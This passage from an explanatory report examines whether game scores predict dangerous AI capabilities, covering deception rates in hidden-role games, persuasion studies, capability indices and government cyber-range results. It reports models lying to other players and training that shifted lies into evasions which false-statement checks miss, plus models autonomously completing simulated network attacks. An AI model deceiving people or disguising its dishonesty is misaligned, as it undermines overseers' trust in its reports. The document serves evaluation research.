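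Small changes to the instructions had large effects. When Casey and colleagues told all the players that one of them knew the death room, Sol's rate of deception fell from 90 percent to zero and Opus's from 100 to 18 percent, though Fable's and Grok's rates stayed high. Telling the informed player that the room was permanently fatal substantially changed only Opus's rate, which fell to 76 percent. A model's honesty in one version of a game is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

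Two methods for making models honest carried over to Four Bridges, although neither was developed for it. Casey and colleagues applied them to Qwen3.6-27B, an open model that had deceived in 86 percent of games. Adjusting the model's internal activity during play reduced the rate to zero when applied at full strength. Additional training on honest answers reduced it to 6 percent.

### Unfamiliar partners and new games

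Deceiving familiar opponents may require less skill than deceiving strangers. Melting Pot, which Leibo and colleagues introduced in 2021, tests how agents trained by reinforcement learning cope with unfamiliar partners. The agents first practise a game among themselves, such as harvesting a shared resource without exhausting it. Testers then put them with agents they have never played with and measure how much reward they earn. More than 80 of these test scenarios exposed weaknesses that training performance had not revealed. The agents cannot send messages, as Casey and colleagues note, so Melting Pot cannot test whether they lie in words.

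Concordia, from Google DeepMind, puts language models in similar situations. One model acts as a game master and describes the world and the results of the players' decisions. In a 2024 contest, agents had to cooperate with unfamiliar partners in new situations, from negotiations to collective action problems. They fell well short of reliable cooperation, especially where they had to persuade others or enforce norms.

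*Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing whether practice at deception transfers, which neither of the previous two projects was designed to do. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on Werewolves and two other hidden-role games. They first trained it to imitate winning play by stronger models, then used reinforcement learning against Gemma-3-27B, with a reward based on whether Qwen won.

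On the training games, the model's win rate against Gemma rose from 33 percent to 57 percent after imitation and 81 percent after reinforcement learning. On three held-out games, it rose from 39 percent to 40 and then 54 percent. The 54 percent is a favorable figure because He and colleagues report the point in training with the best held-out results. A second run fell back to 38 percent after the same amount of training, and ten runs with a lighter version of the procedure averaged 46 percent. A gain of about 6 points from reinforcement learning is therefore a more cautious estimate than 14 or 15.

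The table separates the two roles across all six games. The majority has to find the hidden players, who have to avoid discovery. The model played against Qwen3.8-27B, an opponent not used in its training.

| Role and opponent | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, against Gemma | 26% | 44% | 61% |
| Majority, against the new opponent | 31% | 41% | 57% |
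| Hidden, against Gemma | 46% | 52% | 74% |
| Hidden, against the new opponent | 27% | 38% | 38% |

The model's improvement at finding hidden players carried over to the new opponent. In the hidden role, reinforcement learning added 22 points against Gemma but none against the new opponent, so the model may have learned what fools Gemma in particular. Imitation helped against both, though some of that gain could come from more coherent play rather than better deception.

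Training also changed how the model deceived. As a hidden player, it more often accused someone it knew to be innocent and less often said something it knew to be false. He and colleagues found a similar change outside the games, in AI-LieDar, a test in which an assistant has an incentive to hide bad news. Between the end of imitation training and the end of the longest reinforcement learning run, outright falsehoods fell from 47 to 31 percent of conversations, while evasions and other partial lies rose from 27 to 45 percent. The share of truthful answers did not change significantly, so a check for false statements alone would have wrongly suggested that the model had become more honest.

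Theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want, would be useful for both cooperation and deception. *Can Small LLMs Learn a Robust Theory of Mind via RLVR?* (Sarangi and Salam, 2026) found that training small models on tests of this ability did not help on unseen tests with different characteristics. In an earlier version of the work, *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (Sarangi and Salam, 2025), training a model with 7 billion parameters on one set of stories raised its accuracy on that set from 44 to 83 percent. On a held-out set called OpenToM, the trained versions of the model scored between 57 and 62 percent, and the untrained model scored 59 percent.

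The trained model also did better on questions that should have been harder. It correctly answered 73 percent of those about one character's belief, but 94 percent of those about four nested beliefs (what A thinks B thinks C thinks D thinks). It had probably learned a pattern in how the stories were built. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* reports that such shortcuts can produce up to 99 percent accuracy on some theory-of-mind tasks.

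These results are compatible with He and colleagues' gains on held-out games. All six games in that study have hidden teams and open discussion, so they differ less in structure than Sarangi and Salam's tests do. Neither study shows that training on social games produces a general ability to deceive.

### Persuading real people

Evaluators can also directly measure influence over people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked participants to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with an AI system or a human persuader. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

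The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters who had each reached at least the semifinals of a leading international tournament. They chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than the control conversation did, and AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than they did. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money to charity.

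This is much stronger evidence about influence over people than a rating from games between models. But it doesn't test deception, because the researchers told the AI to persuade by providing information. Games remain useful for studying lies that would be unethical to test on real people.

The experiment also showed that part of the AI's persuasive power came from writing faster and at greater length than people, an advantage that games between models are likely to miss. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. In Among Us or Werewolf, the other players are also language models that can write quickly, so speed and length give a model little advantage.

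## Whether game scores track dangerous capabilities

Game scores could be a useful warning even if playing games doesn't make a model more dangerous, as long as the scores rise and fall with abilities such as hacking. Such a link is plausible because scores on very different benchmarks tend to move together.

### One number behind many scores

Suppose 20 models take a mathematics test, a programming test and a test made up of games, and finish in nearly the same order each time. A single number for each model would then account for most of the variation in scores. That number would estimate what statisticians call a general factor, which is not measured directly.

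Epoch AI, the research group that tested models on Earthborne Rangers, estimates such a number from 41 benchmarks and publishes it as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The formula has the same form as the one Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo applied to Atari and GVGAI, but it uses whole benchmarks instead of single games.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points on the scale and GPT-5 has 150. For a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a discrimination (how steeply scores rise with capability) of 0.1, the formula predicts a score of 27 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 73 percent for GPT-5. If the discrimination is 0.3, the predictions are 5 and 95 percent. The steeper benchmark separates these two models better, but it has little room to distinguish GPT-5 from stronger models.

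A single number per model fits benchmark results well. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 within a field and 0.68 across fields.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation. This sum captured about half of it. The game suite BALROG had a weight of 0.27 in the sum, compared with 0.30 for the science test GPQA Diamond and 0.23 for the programming test SWE-bench Verified. Models that were good at science and programming were therefore usually good at BALROG's games too.

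The factor may look stronger than it is because many models lacked scores on some tests. Epoch AI filled in the missing scores with estimates based on similar cases, and such estimates tend to follow the patterns already in the data.

The second sum was the only other one that stood out from noise, and it barely did. It favoured models that were good at office work and operating a computer but poor at understanding video and very hard mathematics. Its top five models were all versions of Claude, which explains the name "Claudiness". The Factorio Learning Environment, in which models build factories in a video game, had a weight of 0.33 in this second sum and was not among the main contributors to the first. Game benchmarks therefore differ in how closely they follow the general factor. The correlations in *lmgame-Bench* also varied from game to game, though they came from only eight models.

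Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving that ability raises scores on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers work on all of them at once. Benchmark results would look similar in either world, though Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent one.

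The difference affects whether game scores can warn of dangerous capabilities. If the link between games and hacking is deep, a rising game score would suggest that untested abilities were rising too. If it is contingent, it would last only as long as developers kept investing in both. The evidence from training experiments falls somewhere in between. Practice at Snake improved a model's geometry, but training SIMA 2 on games made it worse at science.

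### Which safety tests follow the general factor

*Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) looked for the same pattern in safety research. It calculated a general capability score for dozens of language models and correlated it with their results on safety benchmarks. Many of these benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability, so a developer could present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety, which is what the title refers to.

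More capable models also scored higher on tests of hazardous knowledge, such as facts useful for making weapons. Resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, was much less closely related to general capability. These models are now old, and answering questions about weapons is much easier than making one. But the results suggest that a general score is a better guide to what a model can do than to how it will behave.

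The ECI includes almost no tests of hacking, so hacking needs separate treatment. In *Domain-specific ECI*, Epoch AI added 34 cyber benchmarks and calculated a Cyber ECI. An earlier version, in its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), used about fifteen. That version put Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations in April 2026, about seven months ahead of the existing trend in hacking (90 percent interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead.

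The Cyber ECI can show that a model is unusually good at hacking for its general level. However, Epoch AI scales each specialised index to rise at the same overall pace as the general one, so the Cyber ECI cannot show whether hacking has improved faster than other abilities over the years.

### Games and hacking in 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models' hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. Each model is given a goal and must carry out the whole attack alone. The table shows the results alongside scores on ARC-AGI-3 with its standard harness.

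| Model | ARC-AGI-3 score | Result on AISI's ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% (March) | The Last Ones: 16 of 32 steps on average (April) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | – | The Last Ones: completed in 3 of 10 attempts (April) |
| GPT-5.5 | below 1% | The Last Ones: completed in 3 of 10 attempts (by June) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% (July) | Zero Energy: never completed (December) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% (September) | Zero Energy: completed in all 11 finished runs (December) |
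| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% (November) | Zero Energy: completed in all 12 runs (December) |

The Last Ones is a small, weakly defended network. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, a human expert would need about 20 hours to attack it from start to finish, and Mythos Preview was the first model to do so. AISI reports that a newer version of the model later succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts.

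ARC Prize does not seem to have published a score for Mythos Preview, so the model's success in April can't be compared with a game result. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best ARC-AGI-3 score at the time, 0.5 percent, and got through half of the same attack on average. The mismatch is even clearer for GPT-5.5, which completed the attack three times but scored almost zero on the games.

Zero Energy is much harder because it has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the number of runs and reports that AISI had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer.

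Some of the test conditions favoured the models. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that AISI switched off the models' safeguards, and that the network had automatic protection but no people or AI systems responding to the attack. One standard Windows defence was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest security updates. A configuration error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The network was small and had no real users or cloud services, unlike most organisations' networks. However, AISI notes that the models might have done better with a larger budget, better software around them or a person directing them.

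For the three OpenAI models at the bottom of the table, game scores and hacking results appear to rise together. But the Zero Energy results exaggerate the difference in hacking ability, because they record only whether a model reached the goal. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports results for two of the models on 226 separate challenges. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra solved two and a half times as many challenges as Sol, while its ARC-AGI-3 score was eight times as high.

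Game scores also can't distinguish between models that score near the maximum, even when their dangerous capabilities differ. With the harness that preserves their reasoning, both Astra models score about 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3. On Zero Energy, however, the median time to complete the attack fell from 42.6 hours to 15.4, and the median cost fell from $429 to $168.

### Why rising together proves little

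All three OpenAI models rank in the same order on games and hacking. Two unrelated tests would put three models in the same order one time in six. The agreement is even less surprising here because each model was newer than the last, and newer models from one company tend to be better at nearly everything.Researchers with enough models can check whether general capability explains such agreement by calculating a partial correlation. This is the correlation between games and hacking that remains after accounting for general capability:

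(r_gh − r_gc · r_hc) / √((1 − r_gc²)(1 − r_hc²))

The letters stand for games (g), hacking (h) and general capability (c), so r_gh is the ordinary correlation between game scores and hacking scores. Epoch AI found that the median benchmark has a correlation of 0.90 with the ECI. If game and hacking scores each had that correlation with general capability and nothing else in common, their correlation with each other would be 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the partial correlation would be zero. If their correlation with each other were 0.90 instead, the partial correlation would be about 0.47, and game scores would add some information about hacking that a general index lacks.

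Six models are far too few for this calculation, especially since most have results on only one of the two ranges. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any test, so a sample that covers many years produces high correlations.

Its example is the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, compared with about one hour in March 2025 on METR's earlier tasks. The tasks are mostly in software, and the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

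Time horizons are relevant to risk because long autonomous work is itself a dangerous capability, and they have also risen alongside general capability. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of time horizons. From March to November 2026, time horizons would have grown four- to fivefold at METR's rate, while the best standard score on ARC-AGI-3 rose much more abruptly, from 0.5 to 81.2 percent. Anyone inferring time horizons from the game scores would have seen almost no progress in the spring and a very large jump in the autumn.

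Game scores also depend on the harness. ARC Prize recorded a score of 17.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort with one harness and 98 percent with the other, so researchers comparing game scores with hacking results have to decide which score to use. Ideally, they would give models the same memory, tools and reasoning effort in the game and hacking tests.

Comparing models of similar general strength but different skill at games would be more informative. AISI expects to test models from other companies, which could help. Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher than either Astra model on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness, so if game scores track hacking ability closely, it should also complete Zero Energy. But we would expect the same from its general capability, so a strong model with a low game score would be a better test.

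### What companies use to judge risk

Companies define their risk thresholds by harmful abilities or the pace of progress, not by games. OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability "Critical" if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. It had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High". AISI thinks the Zero Energy results support the Critical rating for both Astra models.

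OpenAI reports tests of whether Astra respects security boundaries and does only the work it has permission to do, which measure behaviour rather than ability. The tests simulate ordinary coding work inside the company, so they are much closer to how the model will be used than a game about hidden roles would be.

Google DeepMind's framework uses general benchmarks only to decide when a new model needs a closer look. Anthropic gives general capability a larger role. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a threshold in Anthropic's July 2026 policy that depends on how fast the company's models are improving overall. Anthropic reaches the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI's contribution is a plausible cause.

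METR used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to measure such progress. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, as summarised in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic had already used a similar index in its risk evaluation of Mythos Preview, according to online notes titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

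Game scores can therefore influence a decision about risk indirectly. Epoch AI's index drew on dozens of benchmarks, including BALROG, so a better BALROG score could slightly raise a model's general score. Faster growth in general scores could then count towards Anthropic's threshold. But none of the companies' thresholds described here refers to a game score.

### False reassurance and false alarms

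A low game score can give false reassurance by making a capable model look harmless. In the spring of 2026, the leading models, including GPT-5.5, scored below 1 percent on ARC-AGI-3, whose puzzles ordinary people could solve in a few minutes. GPT-5.5 completed AISI's 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts, though an evaluator who relied on ARC-AGI-3 would have had good reason to doubt that it could find its way through an unfamiliar computer network.

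The mismatch probably has two causes. The standard harness discarded the models' reasoning between moves, which hid much of their ability at games. The models also knew a great deal about computers, which helps in a network but doesn't help in a world of coloured blocks with invented rules. Letting the models keep their reasoning would correct only the first problem.

A high score can also be misleading. The small neural network that won the 2025 contest could not have taken part in a cyber attack, yet it scored far higher than any leading language model did the following March (on different games). Ranking systems by game score would have placed it above GPT-5.5, which is more dangerous.

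Frieder's contest entry, which runs a compressed open model, is a more recent and less certain case. It scored higher on the public leaderboard than GPT-6 Astra did with the standard harness, but it is unlikely to be better than Astra at hacking. A rule that treated every system scoring above, say, 60 percent as a possible cyber threat would have flagged both.

Evaluators who respond to a false alarm spend time and money testing for hacking ability and find nothing, but a company that is falsely reassured might skip those tests and release a model that can break into networks.

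Games are not necessarily cheaper than direct tests, which makes them less attractive as a first check. ARC Prize's best run with GPT-6 Astra cost about $19,000 for 55 games. At the median cost, the model's 11 successful runs on AISI's Zero Energy range come to less than $5,000. That figure excludes the five months AISI spent designing, building and securing the range, but AISI can reuse it for the next model.

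### What games might catch

The strongest argument for games is that they test how a model responds to something new. A fixed set of hacking or biology questions covers only the dangers its writers thought of, and a model may have been trained on similar questions. Many fixed tests also become too easy. Epoch AI notes that some early comparisons of GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview missed a large difference between them, partly because both scored close to the maximum on several of the benchmarks.

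ARC-AGI-3 is meant to test whether an AI can explore, work out how a world behaves, decide what to aim for, and plan how to get there. An attacker in an unfamiliar network needs to do all four. OpenAI's Critical threshold also mentions new strategies and broad goals, so its wording somewhat resembles a description of the games.

GPT-6 Astra behaved very similarly in the two settings. When ARC Prize let it run code, it wrote a separate set of tools for each game. In a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and one for moving patrols, and checked their predictions against what happened. On Zero Energy, the Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

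A game that brings out such behaviour could alert evaluators before they have built a hacking test hard enough to require it. The evidence for that is only suggestive in this case. ARC Prize had published Astra's game results by September, before AISI published its network results in December, but Irregular's separate hacking challenges also showed a large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol. Zero Energy tests novelty because it has no planted solution, so evaluators can test novelty directly in hacking.

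Using more games does not remove this difficulty. Dhar and colleagues argue mathematically that working with n tasks instead of one tightens the guarantee about performance on further tasks by a factor of about √n, so 100 games would make it about ten times as tight. But the guarantee applies to tasks from the same distribution, and ARC Prize acknowledges that its own games have fixed rules and clear endings, unlike most of the real world. Testing on a hundred more such puzzles would therefore be a better way to predict performance on similar puzzles than on a company's network.

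Games may be more useful where a realistic test would be dangerous or illegal. Evaluators cannot let a model try to make a pathogen, and multiple-choice questions about biology mostly test knowledge. A game with an invented chemistry could test how quickly a model works out an unfamiliar procedure from failed experiments, without teaching anyone anything harmful. Before relying on the score, evaluators would have to show that it predicts success on safe laboratory tasks better than a general capability index does.
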